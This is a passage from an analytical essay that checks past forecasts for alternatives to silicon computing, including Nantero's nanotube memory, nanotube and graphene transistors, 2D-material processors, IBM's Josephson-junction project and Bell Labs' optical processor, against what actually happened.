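None of these products reached the market. IEEE Spectrum's *With $31.5 Million in New Funds, Nantero Keeps Up the Good Fight* (2015) reports the 2002 promise, and Tom's Hardware's *Nantero to roll out Carbon Nanotube memory in 2007* (2006) reports the promise for 2007. Clarke's *Fujitsu is licensee of Nantero’s carbon-nanotube RAM* reports that Fujitsu's chip business took a licence in August 2016 and planned a custom chip by the end of 2018. Nantero's chief executive, Greg Schmergel, gave the 2019 date in Clarke's *CEO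 interview* and expected samples of a larger, stand-alone memory late that year. eeNews Analog's *First carbon nanotube NRAM products due in 2020, says Nantero* (2020) gives the next date.

The due date was never more than about two and a half years away. As with HP's memristor, the missed dates were evidence about the next one. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record, gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes, so after the six misses up to 2020, the next promise had a one in eight chance of being kept. The rule treats the promises as separate trials, which they weren't, but it is a better starting point than the company's confidence.

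Nantero did make working chips. Lockheed Martin bought its government business in 2008, and an NRAM device flew on the space shuttle Atlantis in 2009 without errors, according to the company. A later chief executive, Rob Snowberger, said that Nantero had never had trouble filling small orders because it could always find some working parts on a wafer. But a commercial memory manufacturer has to sell nearly all the parts on each wafer.

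The company had raised a total of $78 million by 2015, over $110 million by 2018 and over $140 million by 2020. By 2015 it had also earned more than $50 million from licences and patents.

### Why the dates kept moving

Schmergel blamed the purity that factories required. He recalled that nobody had processed nanotubes to less than 1 per cent impurity when Nantero began, and that the company then discovered it needed less than 10 parts per billion, a target a million times stricter. Nantero had to invent a process, which eventually reached less than one part per billion.

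Chip factories also refused to move or modify equipment for a newcomer, and Schmergel summarised their attitude as "we won't buy any new equipment for you". IEEE Spectrum's *Carbon Nanotube Memory Company's Ship May Finally Come In* takes both quotations from a report by the market analysts BCC Research, who thought the Fujitsu licence had at last put Nantero in a position to succeed.

Schmergel's account explains the first missed dates better than the later ones. Nantero announced in November 2006 that it had solved the contamination problem. If it had, contamination can't explain why there was no product in 2018. Snowberger gave other reasons in a 2022 interview with EE Times, which StatNano republished as *Leading a Carbon Nanotube Innovator Out of the Valley of Death*. Nantero had struggled to pay for the development work that Fujitsu's milestones required. An earlier attempt to replace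 DRAM ended because Nantero ran out of time in a partner's factory before it could eliminate the small share of bits that didn't work properly.

Snowberger called those earlier bits "two-sigma" and the latest ones "five-sigma", with six-sigma as the goal. If these terms have their usual statistical meaning, about 4.6 per cent of bits fail at two sigma, 0.6 in a million at five and two in a billion at six. The 256-megabit chip planned for Fujitsu would therefore have had about 12 million bad bits at two sigma, 150 at five and an average of 0.5 at six. Memory chips can correct or replace some bad bits, so five-sigma quality was progress, but a 16-gigabit chip like those Nantero wanted to sell against DRAM would still have had nearly 10,000 bad bits at five sigma.

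Nantero also expected flash memory to stop improving. Schmergel said in March 2008 that "Flash is hitting the scaling wall", according to Xconomy's *Nantero’s Carbon-Nanotube-Based Chips Could Outdo Other Types of Computer Memory* (2008). Eight years later, IEEE Spectrum reported a widespread view that flash could not improve any further. But manufacturers kept making flash denser by stacking its cells. Like 3D XPoint, NRAM would have had to compete on cost with memories that factories were already making in enormous volumes.

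### What became of NRAM

New owners bought Nantero in August 2021 and put Snowberger in charge. A year later, in the EE Times interview, Snowberger promised a competitive memory chip within 24 months and thought a simpler one could make the company profitable within six months. In December 2023, Nantero was still presenting NRAM as a replacement for DRAM in Sen's slides, *Carbon Nanotube Memory Device (NRAM®)* (2023). The 24 months ran out in August 2024. That month, an auctioneer sold equipment from Nantero's Massachusetts site (HGP Auction, *Nantero*, 2024), and the company shut down.

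Development continued for a few more months in Japan. The materials company Zeon had bought Nantero's patents on the nanotube material and was leading a government-funded project to replace DRAM with NRAM. Zeon's *Business Strategy Vision* (2023), the plan for the project, forecast commercial use around 2031 and about a tenth of the DRAM market by 2035. It rated NRAM as a DRAM replacement at level 2 on the standard nine-level scale of technology readiness, where a technology is little more than a formulated concept. It also listed the switching mechanism as unknown, although Nantero had been describing that mechanism to journalists for years.

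Reviewers urged the team to investigate the mechanism first. By the summer of 2024 it had found that, in the dense, nanometre-scale cells a DRAM replacement would need, the switch was a film of titanium dioxide, which the current changed into a conducting oxide, Ti₂O₃. The tubes were not moving in and out of contact. The *Minutes of the 32nd Industrial Structure Transformation Working Group* (2025), from Japan's economy ministry, METI, report that the oxide wears out after about a million switches, while DRAM lasts for about a trillion. A program that rewrote one cell every microsecond would wear it out in about a second.

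Titanium oxide had also caused the switching that HP attributed to its molecules. In NRAM the titanium may have come from the titanium nitride layer that Nantero placed between the nanotubes and the electrode, though the minutes don't identify its source. Nantero had claimed 100 billion cycles without failure. Those measurements may have been genuine, since the ministry described the earlier results as "champion data" (data from the best devices) and the new finding concerned denser cells. But the forecasts were about dense memory, where the explanation was wrong. HP's researchers had found their own error by taking devices apart, so Nantero or its investors could have made a similar check many years earlier.

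In September 2024, Zeon asked to stop the project, and a working group at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) agreed in May 2025. The project had cost ¥4.8 billion of a planned ¥9.1 billion, with ¥3.2 billion of the total coming from the government, according to METI slides. NEDO, the Japanese funding agency, lists the work as "Completed in FY2025" on its English page, *Next-generation Digital Infrastructure Construction*, so anyone scoring forecasts from that page alone could record the cancelled project as finished.

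### IBM's programme

IBM and a group in Delft each made one of the first nanotube transistors in 1998. In October 2012 IBM announced that it had placed and tested 10,000 nanotube devices on one chip. It placed the tubes chemically, by cutting trenches lined with one oxide into a surface made of another and dipping the chip in a soapy solution of nanotubes, which stuck only in the trenches.

In *IBM Researchers Making Carbon Nanotube Production a Reality* (Weiss, 2012), an IBM spokeswoman said a commercial chip would need about a billion circuits per square centimetre, 100,000 times as many as IBM had achieved. The researchers hoped to have the basic processes ready by 2017. In 2014 IBM was aiming for commercial readiness soon after 2020. Haensch expected progress in silicon to have stalled by then, and Fierce Network quoted him as saying, "There really is nothing else."

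To go from 10,000 devices in 2012 to a billion in 2020, IBM had to double the number about every six months, four times as fast as Moore's law after 1975. This was conceivable, because a better way of placing tubes could have increased the number in one jump. But IBM also had to bring the tubes 25 times closer together and remove nearly all the metallic ones. It had carefully simulated a complete Power7 processor and predicted that nanotubes would give it five times the speed of silicon. IBM ran these simulations on the assumption that its team would solve the manufacturing problems, so they weren't evidence of when it would.

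IBM made progress on some of these problems. In 2015 its researchers bonded metal directly to the ends of the tubes, which kept the contact resistance from rising as the contact shrank. In 2017 they reported a complete nanotube transistor with a footprint of 40 nanometres. IBM had told eeNews Europe that the project would survive beyond 2020 only if it overcame all the major hurdles. In 2021 IBM announced a 2 nm test chip made with thin sheets of silicon, and by 2022 Snowberger was describing IBM as having given up on nanotubes.

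As of 2026, IBM has no commercial nanotube technology. If "soon after 2020" meant 2022, the goal is now four years late. IBM deserves some credit for naming the obstacles and saying in advance what would end the project, which Nantero did not do in its announcements.

### Working nanotube processors

Max Shulaker and colleagues at Stanford built the first nanotube computer in 2013. It had 178 transistors, each with about 10 to 200 tubes, and ran at 1 kHz. It handled one bit at a time but could switch between two programs, one that counted and one that sorted numbers. The team burned out the metallic tubes with current and arranged the circuits so that crooked tubes couldn't cause a wrong connection.

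Shulaker then moved to MIT, where his group, including Gage Hills and Christian Lau, built a 16-bit processor in 2019. It had more than 14,000 transistors, about 80 times as many as the Stanford computer, and ran standard 32-bit instructions. Unlike the Stanford computer, it used both complementary transistor types that modern logic needs. Its top speed was about 1 MHz, whereas Intel's 80386, which had transistors of roughly similar size, started at 16 MHz in 1985.

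The MIT team designed its chip to work with some metallic tubes left in. A metallic tube in a logic gate shifts the gate's output voltage, so a 0 comes out slightly too high or a 1 slightly too low. The next gate can still read the signal correctly if the error is small enough. The team found that some pairs of gates tolerate such errors much better than others, and its design software avoided the vulnerable pairs. The team calculated that this reduced the required purity for a large chip from 99.999999 per cent to 99.99 per cent, which suppliers could already provide.

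In the billion-transistor example, this raises the permissible number of metallic tubes from 60 to 600,000. Those tubes still waste power, and the method doesn't fix missing or badly placed tubes. But it lowered the required purity from a level chemists might never reach to one they had already achieved. A 2012 forecast that extrapolated only from improvements in purity would have missed this.

In 2020 Shulaker's group reported making nanotube transistors in two commercial factories, one owned by Analog Devices and the other by the contract chipmaker SkyWater. The group cut the time to deposit nanotubes on a 200 mm wafer from two days to 150 seconds. This took nanotubes to the pilot-line stage, although leading factories use larger wafers and much finer processes. When EE Times asked about this work in 2022, Snowberger said that, from what he had heard, Nantero was far ahead.

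SkyWater's work continued after Nantero closed. In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, MIT and other universities presented a chip made in its factory, with nanotube transistors and resistive memory stacked on top of silicon circuits. In early tests, it performed about four times as well as a comparable flat chip. IBM had hoped nanotubes would replace silicon, but this chip uses both.

### Chinese work

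Researchers at Peking University have concentrated on faster transistors and denser tubes. In 2020 Lijun Liu and colleagues reported aligned arrays with a semiconducting purity of over 99.9999 per cent and 100 to 200 tubes per micrometre, which meets IBM's target spacing of 8 nanometres. A ring of five inverters made from these tubes oscillated at about 8 GHz. A processor made from the same tubes could be slower, because a signal in a processor may pass through dozens of gates in each clock cycle.

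The tubes also varied. Steffen (2023), in slides for the American company Carbon Technology, judged that China led in nanotubes processed from solution, but noted that the performance of 300 of Liu's transistors varied widely. Sorting the tubes leaves a polymer coating on them, and Steffen doubted that anyone could remove it without damaging the tubes. Carbon Technology has a commercial interest in nanotubes, but wide variation is a serious problem for any large circuit because the designer has to allow for the worst transistors.

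In 2023 the university's researchers made a six-transistor nanotube memory cell covering just under one square micrometre, about the size that silicon manufacturers had reached with the 90 nm process nearly 20 years earlier. A year later they built a small AI processor with 3,000 nanotube transistors. It identified handwritten digits with 88 per cent accuracy while using 295 microwatts. They also simulated a more capable version and calculated that it could run at 850 MHz.

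The AI processor had about a fifth as many transistors as MIT's 2019 chip, so the rapid growth in transistor count between 2013 and 2019 did not continue in the next prominent chip. However, the two chips had different purposes, and transistor counts don't measure how much the transistors themselves improved. As of 2026, no company sells a nanotube processor. Snowberger said in 2022 that the industry generally expected nanotube transistors in about ten years, so that forecast remains open until about 2032.

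## Graphene and other materials a few atoms thick

Graphene is the carbon sheet that forms a nanotube when rolled up. A flat sheet can cover a whole wafer, so engineers can cut transistors out of it instead of placing billions of separate tubes. But plain graphene, unlike most nanotubes, is not a semiconductor.

### Why graphene can't switch off

A semiconductor's band gap is the energy needed to free an electron that is stuck in place so it can carry current. Scientific American's *Graphene Finally Gets an Electronic On/Off Switch* explains that regular graphene has no band gap. The energy levels of stuck and free electrons touch, so some electrons are always free to move. The gate of a graphene transistor can change how many are free, but it can't reduce the number to nearly zero.

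The same unusual energy levels make graphene an excellent conductor. Its electrons move as if they had no mass, and they rarely bounce backwards. Engineers measure this ease of movement as mobility, which is how fast charge drifts in a given electric field.

A logic switch also needs a high on/off ratio, which is the current when the switch is on divided by the current when it is off. Digital electronics needs a ratio of about 100,000, but transistors made from large sheets of plain graphene usually have one between 2 and 20. At a ratio of 10, a billion transistors that are switched off leak as much current as 100 million carry when switched on, compared with 10,000 at a ratio of 100,000.

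The number of electrons that heat alone can lift across a gap of energy E falls roughly as

exp(−E/2kT)

where kT is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. A gap of 0.1 eV, about the most that researchers had achieved by cutting graphene into narrow ribbons, reduces the number only sevenfold. A gap of 0.5 eV reduces it by a factor of about 15,000, and silicon's gap of 1.1 eV by more than a billion. This is only a rough guide to the on/off ratio, since real transistors also leak through defects and contacts.

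### IBM's transistor of 2010

In February 2010 IBM announced a graphene transistor with a 240-nanometre gate and a cutoff frequency of 100 GHz. *100 GHz Transistors from Wafer Scale Epitaxial Graphene* (Lin, Dimitrakopoulos and colleagues, 2010) compared it with silicon transistors of the same gate length, which reached about 40 GHz. IEEE Spectrum reported the comparison under the headline *IBM demonstrates graphene transistor twice as fast as silicon*.

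A cutoff frequency is the frequency above which a transistor no longer amplifies current, not a clock speed. It matters for radio circuits, where a transistor never has to switch off completely. Even there, the device amplified power only up to 10 GHz. Because it had no band gap, its current also kept rising with the drain voltage instead of levelling off as it would in an ordinary silicon transistor.

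The choice of gate length also favoured graphene. Intel's 2011 transistors had 26-nanometre gates, about a ninth as long as the graphene transistor's. If cutoff frequency rises in inverse proportion to gate length, a silicon transistor with a gate that short would reach about 370 GHz. Graphene transistors could shrink too, but Intel was mass-producing the silicon ones within two years of IBM's announcement.

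The forecasts that accompanied the device were more cautious than the headlines. MIT Technology Review (2010) expected the first uses to be in analog military electronics and reported that IBM was years away from commercial development. *Epitaxial Graphenes on Silicon Carbide* (2010), a review of the field, also described high-frequency transistors as the likely first application. According to Popular Science's *IBM Demonstrates 100GHz Graphene-Based Transistors*, radar and communication devices could follow "within the next few years", while processors might take "another decade at least".

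The forecast about processors has held, since nobody sells a graphene processor in 2026. But "at least" sets only a minimum, so the forecast would also have been right if they had arrived in 2021, and it will still be right if they never arrive. The forecast about radio was more informative but less accurate, because by 2023 the early commercial activity in graphene electronics was in sensors and in devices that handle light.

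### Three attempts at a band gap

Researchers have reported a band gap in graphene several times. In the most persistent line of work, they heat a silicon carbide crystal until silicon evaporates from its surface and the remaining carbon forms graphene. The crystal underneath can disturb the graphene's energy levels enough to open a gap.

*Substrate-induced band gap opening in epitaxial graphene* (2007) reported a gap of 0.26 eV. By the formula above, a gap of that size reduces the number of free electrons by a factor of only about 150. *Semiconducting graphene from highly ordered substrate interactions* (2015), from Edward Conrad's group at Georgia Tech, reported a gap of more than 0.5 eV in the first carbon layer to form. The growth conditions had to be exact, and samples grown just 20 °C cooler had no gap.

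In January 2024 another Georgia Tech group, working with Tianjin University, reported a band gap of 0.6 eV in the same layer. *Ultrahigh-mobility semiconducting epitaxial graphene on silicon carbide* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2024) also reports a mobility of up to 5,500 cm²/V·s, ten times its figure for silicon. An earlier study had measured a mobility of just 1 cm²/V·s in this layer.

But the mobility of 5,500 came from test strips without a gate. The transistor that the team built had a mobility of 22, which is 250 times lower and far worse than silicon's. The team blamed poor electrical contacts and the insulator under the gate, which scattered the charge. Better contacts and insulators might fix these problems, but a transistor needs both parts to work, so the lower figure is the relevant one for now.

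Georgia Tech's researchers measured an on/off ratio of about 10,000 in the transistor, and Zhao and colleagues predicted a million for an optimised device. Nine years earlier, in 2015, Conrad had told Chemistry World that colleagues at the university were already making transistors with a ratio of around a million.

Basic research on the layer continues. In October 2026, *Site-Specific Orbital Symmetry Breaking in Epitaxial Graphene on Silicon Carbide* reported measurements of how the layer's electrons differ from those in ordinary graphene.

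### The Graphene Flagship

The European Commission made the largest public promise about graphene in 2013, when it launched the Graphene Flagship, a ten-year, €1 billion programme. Chemistry World's *A decade on how has the EU's €1 billion gamble* lists the programme's aims as faster and more reliable electronic and optical devices, longer-lasting batteries and greener building materials.

*Ten years of research, innovation and collaboration*, the Graphene Flagship's evaluation of itself after it ended, concludes that the programme delivered on 80 per cent of its original promises, based on reports from most of its research team leaders. They counted 67 of 77 scientific and technical objectives (87 per cent) as met, but only 17 of 29 "systems-level targets" (59 per cent). The lower rate is probably the better indicator of usable technology.

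The Graphene Flagship acknowledged that the early hype in electronics had been about transparent conducting films and a revolution in semiconductors, but that "the commercial reality is very different". Graphene films struggled to compete with indium tin oxide, the established material, and graphene's lack of a band gap limited its use as a semiconductor.

The programme did better elsewhere. It counted 108 products and 20 spin-off companies, one of which is developing brain implants. Physics Today's *Europe's experiment in funding graphene research is paying off* mentions a tennis racket, a bicycle tyre and a motorcycle helmet. According to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem*, Jari Kinaret, the programme's director, said the spin-offs had attracted around €130 million in private money, against €400 million from the Commission, and suggested calling this a 30 per cent return on investment. That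 is generous, because the €130 million is what investors put into the companies, not what the companies earned.

The €400 million is well short of the billion-euro budget. The total exceeds a billion only if it includes other European and national graphene projects, and on that basis the Flagship estimates about €2 billion of public funding from 2005 to 2022. Kinaret says the effects of such a programme become measurable only 10 to 15 years after it ends, which would be between 2033 and 2038. That timescale is reasonable for batteries and implants, but for processors the Flagship had already shifted its attention to other materials.

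### The processors of 2025

The main replacement for graphene is molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), a layer of molybdenum atoms between two layers of sulphur. It has a band gap without any special treatment, and it is thin enough for the gate to control well. But it is slower than graphene. Zhao and colleagues put the mobility of such materials at up to about 300, far below graphene's. MoS₂ is still more useful for logic, which needs switches that turn off.

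In spring 2025, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a processor called WUJI, built from 5,900 MoS₂ transistors. The processor runs standard 32-bit instructions from RISC-V, an open instruction set (*A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors*). The previous record for a processor of this kind was 115 transistors, according to China Daily's *Fudan team develops new kind of chips* (2025).

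WUJI ran at 1 kHz. All its transistors are n-type, so it lacks the complementary pairs that keep ordinary chips from drawing much current while idle. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor on two-dimensional semiconductor platform* (Zhang and Li, 2025) gives its size as 6 mm by 6 mm, with 24 chips on a 4-inch sapphire wafer. That is about 6,100 square micrometres per transistor, including wiring and connections. A modern silicon factory can fit more than half a million transistors into that area.

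The reported yield of 99.77 per cent probably refers to inverters, since the wafer held only 24 processors and no share of 24 comes to that figure. If WUJI is equivalent to about 2,950 inverters and faults occur at random, an average copy would contain about seven faulty inverters, and only one copy in 900 would be perfect. At least one copy worked, so either the faults were clustered or the working chip was much better than average.

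In June 2025 a team at Penn State reported a computer that uses MoS₂ for its n-type transistors and tungsten diselenide for its p-type transistors. It has only one instruction, which programs repeat to build every other operation. *World's first 2D-material CMOS computer makes debut* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a top speed of 25 kHz, a power consumption of a few picowatts and an energy of about 100 picojoules each time an inverter switches. The picowatt figure must refer to an idle circuit, because one inverter switching 25,000 times a second at 100 picojoules uses 2.5 microwatts. The switching energy is about 5,000 times what the average transistor used per clock cycle in the processor that Reed and Tour described in 2000.

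| Chip, 2025 | Material | Transistors | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan's WUJI | MoS₂ | 5,900 | 1 kHz |
| Penn State's computer | MoS₂ and tungsten diselenide | Over 1,000 | Up to 25 kHz |
| Apple's M3 Ultra | Silicon | 184 billion | About 4 GHz |

Apple's chip had about 31 million times as many transistors as WUJI and a clock 4 million times as fast. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, may be a fairer comparison. WUJI has more than twice as many transistors as the 4004, but the 4004 ran about 700 times as fast.

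The record of 115 transistors dates from 2017, so the number doubled about every 17 months until 2025. At that pace, these processors would match the M3 Ultra's transistor count in about 2060. Progress could be much quicker if a commercial factory took over the work, because such factories already print billions of small features. Progress could also stall, since the number of transistors in prominent nanotube processors rose 80-fold in six years and then stopped growing.

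The researchers' own forecasts were modest. Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) reports that Fudan's group mentioned edge computing, the processing of data close to where a device collects it, as a possible use. Penn State's team expected development to be gradual.

### The imec, ASML and TSMC result

In June 2026, three organisations central to the silicon industry presented transistors made from these materials: imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most large chipmakers; ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips; and TSMC. In a statement, imec said the work brought "industry-ready" transistors closer.

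The team made n-type transistors from molybdenum disulfide and p-type ones from tungsten disulfide or tungsten diselenide, all on one 300 mm wafer. The distance from one gate to the next was 50 nanometres, close to the 48 nanometres of a "5 nm" silicon chip. Earlier transistors of this kind often had short channels but large contacts, because smaller contacts have higher resistance. Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer* (2026) quotes imec's Gouri Sankar Kar as saying that the team shrank the whole device for the first time without making it perform worse.

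They did this by reversing the usual order of construction. They first filled trenches with tungsten to serve as contacts, then laid the atom-thin film over them and added the gate on top. Both types of transistor turn off at zero gate voltage, which Kar attributes to this order.

The team counted a transistor as working if its on/off ratio was above 100,000, and 94 per cent passed. That ratio is thousands of times higher than plain graphene's, but a 94 per cent yield is far too low for a chip. If failures were random, a circuit of 100 such transistors would have a 1 in 490 chance of having no failures, and a copy of WUJI made with them would have about 350 failed transistors. Fudan's yield was much higher, but its transistors were far larger.

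The result is hard to place among the six stages between a device and installed computing power. The team used pilot-line equipment but announced only individual transistors, which belong to the first stage. Fudan had made a full chip, which is the third stage, but on a small sapphire wafer. Nobody has yet made a full chip from these materials on pilot-line equipment. *ASML, TSMC and imec make industrial grade transistors from 2D materials* (2026) reports that Kar called the work a "300-mm test platform" and invited other companies to help improve the devices.

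### When products might arrive

Projected product dates vary widely. *TSMC, ASML, and Imec target 2D chip mass production in Taiwan* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the three partners aim for mass production there within five years, which makes the deadline July 2031.

imec's roadmaps suggest a longer wait for processors. Its 2022 roadmap introduced atom-thin channels at the 0.2 nm node in 2036, two years after the 0.3 nm node. The 2026 version doesn't reach 0.3 nm until 2038, as Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports. If the new channels still come one node later, they will arrive in about 2040. The 0.3 nm node was 12 years away in 2022 and is still 12 years away in 2026.

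Both dates could be right if they refer to different products. imec also proposes using the new transistors among the wires above finished silicon circuits, or on the back of the wafer, where larger, slower transistors would be acceptable. A chip of that kind in 2031 would satisfy the forecast of mass production without replacing silicon in the processor's main transistors. Anyone scoring the forecast should decide now whether such a chip would count.

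### Two ways to read the result

A sceptic can point out that this announcement, like many earlier ones, covers single transistors. It gives no circuit speed, lifetime or cost. The team also transfers the film from elsewhere, and the usual transfer methods are too slow for a factory. Support from a large company does not guarantee success either, since IBM gave up on nanotubes and Intel on Optane.

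On the other hand, TSMC has less to lose than earlier partners did. A successful memristor would have competed with SK hynix's own DRAM, whereas TSMC sells finished wafers and can keep its customers whatever the channel is made of. The new material would also replace only one part of a CMOS transistor. Chipmakers have made such substitutions before, including copper wires in the late 1990s and a new gate insulator in 2007. If those are the right comparison, the new material's prospects look much better than Nantero's did.

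But that class also includes failures. In 2013 imec made transistors with channels of indium gallium arsenide, another fast semiconductor, on 300 mm silicon wafers, and hoped chipmakers would use them from the 7 nm generation. Chips of that generation went on sale in 2018 with silicon channels, and no chipmaker has since adopted indium gallium arsenide for processors. This is the closest precedent for the 2026 result, which involved the same research centre, wafer size and part of the transistor.

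TSMC and ASML's involvement makes eventual use more likely than a university demonstration would, but it is weak evidence for processors by 2031. A working memory array from the same production line would be much stronger evidence, because thousands of neighbouring transistors would have to work together.

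## Superconducting, optical and DNA computers

Engineers hoped that nanotubes and atom-thin crystals would improve the transistor, and that superconducting, optical and DNA computers would replace it. Each of these replacements ran into a different problem. IBM built superconducting switches that were fast enough, but never managed to build the memory they needed. Light proved much better at carrying data than at processing it. A DNA computer solved a small puzzle in 1994, but the same method would need impossible amounts of DNA for a large one.

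### How a Josephson junction switches

In 1962 Brian Josephson, a student at Cambridge, predicted that pairs of electrons would tunnel through a very thin insulating layer in a superconducting wire. As long as the current stayed below a critical value, there would be no voltage across the layer. Above that value a voltage appears, about 3 millivolts in IBM's devices. A circuit can treat the two states as 0 and 1. A magnetic field lowers the critical current, so a small current in a neighbouring wire can switch the junction.

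Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen (2012) report in *Superconductivity at IBM* that chains of IBM's logic gates made from these switches had delays as short as 13 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per gate. Silicon CMOS did not reach similar delays until the 90 nm node, more than 20 years later.

A whole computer would have been much slower than its gates. Once one of IBM's junctions had switched on, it stayed on even when the current fell well below the critical value. IBM therefore ran the logic on alternating current, which reset all the gates when it passed through zero at the end of every clock cycle. If the current reversed too quickly, a gate could skip the reset and go straight into the "on" state of the opposite polarity, an error called punchthrough. According to Gallagher and colleagues, a large machine might have tolerated a cycle of 2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), but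 probably not one of 1 nanosecond. So the clock probably could not have reached 1 GHz, however fast the gates were.

### IBM's project and its missing memory

IBM had already given up on one superconducting computer. In 1956 it put about 100 people to work on the cryotron, a switch in which the magnetic field from one superconducting wire destroys the superconductivity of another. It stopped in 1965 because too few of the circuits worked.

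By then Juri Matisoo of IBM had started working on Josephson junctions, and in 1966 he reported one that switched in under a nanosecond. IBM built a research programme around his devices from 1967 (Mody 2016). The US National Security Agency paid about a quarter of the costs from late 1972 because it wanted a computer fast enough to break Soviet codes. In the early 1980s the project employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year.

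In 1975 even Robert Keyes of IBM, later a well-known critic of proposed successors to the transistor, called Josephson devices "the most likely candidate" for much larger and faster computers.

In 1980 IBM asked a committee under Emerson Pugh to predict how far silicon would improve over the next 15 years and whether Josephson logic could overtake it. The committee estimated that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. It also found that shrinking silicon had caused less trouble with heat than anyone had hoped. Later that year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the Josephson project. Joseph Logue, one of the other three, thought the project had been so badly managed that nobody could tell whether the technology was at fault. He took over as director and asked for two years to find out.

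The planned prototype had a target clock speed of 300 MHz, or 3.3 nanoseconds per cycle. To test this, IBM assembled three chips that reproduced a critical signal path through the machine. They ran at 270 MHz, or 3.7 nanoseconds per cycle, only 10 per cent short of the target. The path contained about ten gates in a row, which would have taken 0.13 nanoseconds in total at the record speed of 13 picoseconds each. Most of the cycle went on tasks such as sending signals between chips, reaching the memory and resetting the gates.

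In this test, the team replaced the memory chip, which was late, with a length of wire that delayed the signal by 1 nanosecond. The design called for a cache, a small fast memory close to the processor, that would hold 4 kilobits and deliver any of them in a nanosecond. IBM's laboratories in New York and Zurich both worked on the cache, and neither produced a reliable design.

Physics was part of the difficulty. A Josephson memory cell stores a bit as a current that circulates in a superconducting loop without fading. The magnetic flux through such a loop comes in fixed units, so to hold one unit the loop needs roughly

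L × I = Φ₀ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers

where L is the loop's inductance, which falls as the loop shrinks, and I is the current. A smaller loop therefore needs a larger current, and the junctions have to carry it. The designs also left very little room for variation between one junction and the next.

Critics had long predicted a different failure, arguing that nobody could make the thin insulating layers uniform enough for computer chips. By mid-1983 IBM's development line had reduced the variation in critical current across a chip to 10 to 15 per cent either way, which met most of its goals.

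Pugh repeated the comparison with silicon when Logue's two years were up, and IBM cancelled the project on 23 September 1983. By then the expected speed advantage over silicon at launch was only about threefold, and it was shrinking. If silicon improved by 20 per cent a year, a threefold lead would last six years. Silicon memory had improved even faster. Intel's first DRAM chip held 1 kilobit in 1970, and by 1983 64-kilobit chips were standard. DRAM was too slow to serve as the cache, but by about 1988 IBM had a silicon cache chip that held 5 kilobits, responded in under a nanosecond and worked at room temperature.

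The public forecasts for the project had been fairly restrained. In October 1982 National Geographic described a refrigerated computer the size of a grapefruit that would be ten times as fast as the best machines of the day. It reported that IBM hoped to have a prototype "in a few years". When asked whether it would matter commercially, IBM's Lewis Branscomb replied, "I'll tell you in the 1990s." IBM closed the project less than a year later.

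### After IBM

Japan's government ran its own Josephson programme from 1981 to 1989, which offers a test of Logue's suspicion that management was the problem. The Japanese laboratories got further than IBM had. In 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a 4-bit processor with a 1.1 GHz clock and a memory chip of the size IBM had wanted. *A multichip superconducting microcomputer ETL-JC1* (Takada, Nakagawa and colleagues, 1991) describes the first Josephson computer to run a stored program, with 1 kilobit of working memory. But the Japanese programme concluded, as IBM had, that silicon was advancing too quickly to catch, so better management might have produced a better prototype but probably not a product.

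Interest was reviving by 2016, when Mody linked the revival to the slowing of Moore's law. Newer designs represent a bit as a very short pulse, after which the junction resets itself, so punchthrough is no longer a problem. The main argument for them now is that they use less energy. Cooling uses up much of the saving, because thermodynamics requires at least 70 watts of refrigeration power for every watt of heat removed at 4.2 kelvin (−269 °C), and real refrigerators need several times as much. In 2024 researchers at imec proposed a superconducting machine the size of a shoebox with the computing power of a data centre. Its main memory would be ordinary DRAM, cooled only to 77 kelvin.

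At least one forecast from the revival can be checked soon. In June 2025 the start-up Snowcap Compute told Reuters that it aimed to produce a first, basic superconducting chip by the end of 2026, and full systems later. It expected about 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips, even after accounting for the power used for cooling. A working chip this month would meet the deadline but provide little evidence for the efficiency figure, which applies to a complete system.

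Josephson junctions did succeed outside ordinary computing. They are the basis of very sensitive magnetic sensors and of the quantum processors IBM builds today.

### The Bell Labs optical processor of 1990

Optical computing also attracted forecasts. In the April 1986 issue of Optics & Photonics News, the physicist Hyatt Gibbs wrote that in 20 years (2006) the central processors of the most powerful computers might run on pulses of light.

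In January 1990 AT&T's Bell Labs showed a processor that seemed to bring this closer. A team led by Alan Huang had built it from lasers, lenses, mirrors and four arrays of optical switches. Each array had six rows of eight switches, according to the laboratory's status report, *Optical Digital Computers* (1990). The switches, invented by David Miller and colleagues, were partly electronic. Light falling on one changed the voltage across it, which changed how much of a second beam it let through.

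Time's *Harnessing The Speed of Light* reported that the processor had no permanent memory and could only count. It ran at 1 MHz, slower than most personal computers of the day. The team had run individual switches at 2 GHz, but this took so much laser power that they couldn't run a large array at the same speed.

Huang told Time that about 30 per cent of supercomputers would use optical connections by 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Unveils Laser-Based Prototype Chip* (1990) reported his view that entire computers could be built around optical chips by the turn of the century. Nobody sells such a computer in 2026, so the second forecast is 26 years late. The first is harder to score without a count of how many supercomputers used optical connections in 1995, but it got the trend right, since optical links between computer cabinets later became common.

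Others were more sceptical. Joseph Goodman of Stanford, who had once taught Huang, said the first commercial general-purpose optical computer would appear "between the year 2000 and infinity", and perhaps closer to infinity. This forecast was hard to prove wrong, but it gave readers a better idea of the odds than Huang's did. In a more specific prediction from 1992, collected by Elon University, the computer designer Gordon Bell said the best use of the technology would be to switch signals between optical fibres, and that this would come perhaps ten years before an optical computer.

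IBM had studied optical computing in the 1960s and concluded that light was good for transmission and connections but used too much energy for computing. Tech Monitor wondered in its report on the Bell Labs machine whether that would prove "a very expensive mistake", but IBM's conclusion turned out to be about right.

### Why light carries data well and switches badly

An electrical signal has to charge the whole wire to the signal voltage, so sending it farther takes more energy. A light signal only has to deliver enough energy to charge a small detector at the far end. *Are optical transistors the logical next step?* (Miller, 2010) explains that this can almost remove the effect of distance on energy. Beams of different colours can also share a fibre without disturbing one another.

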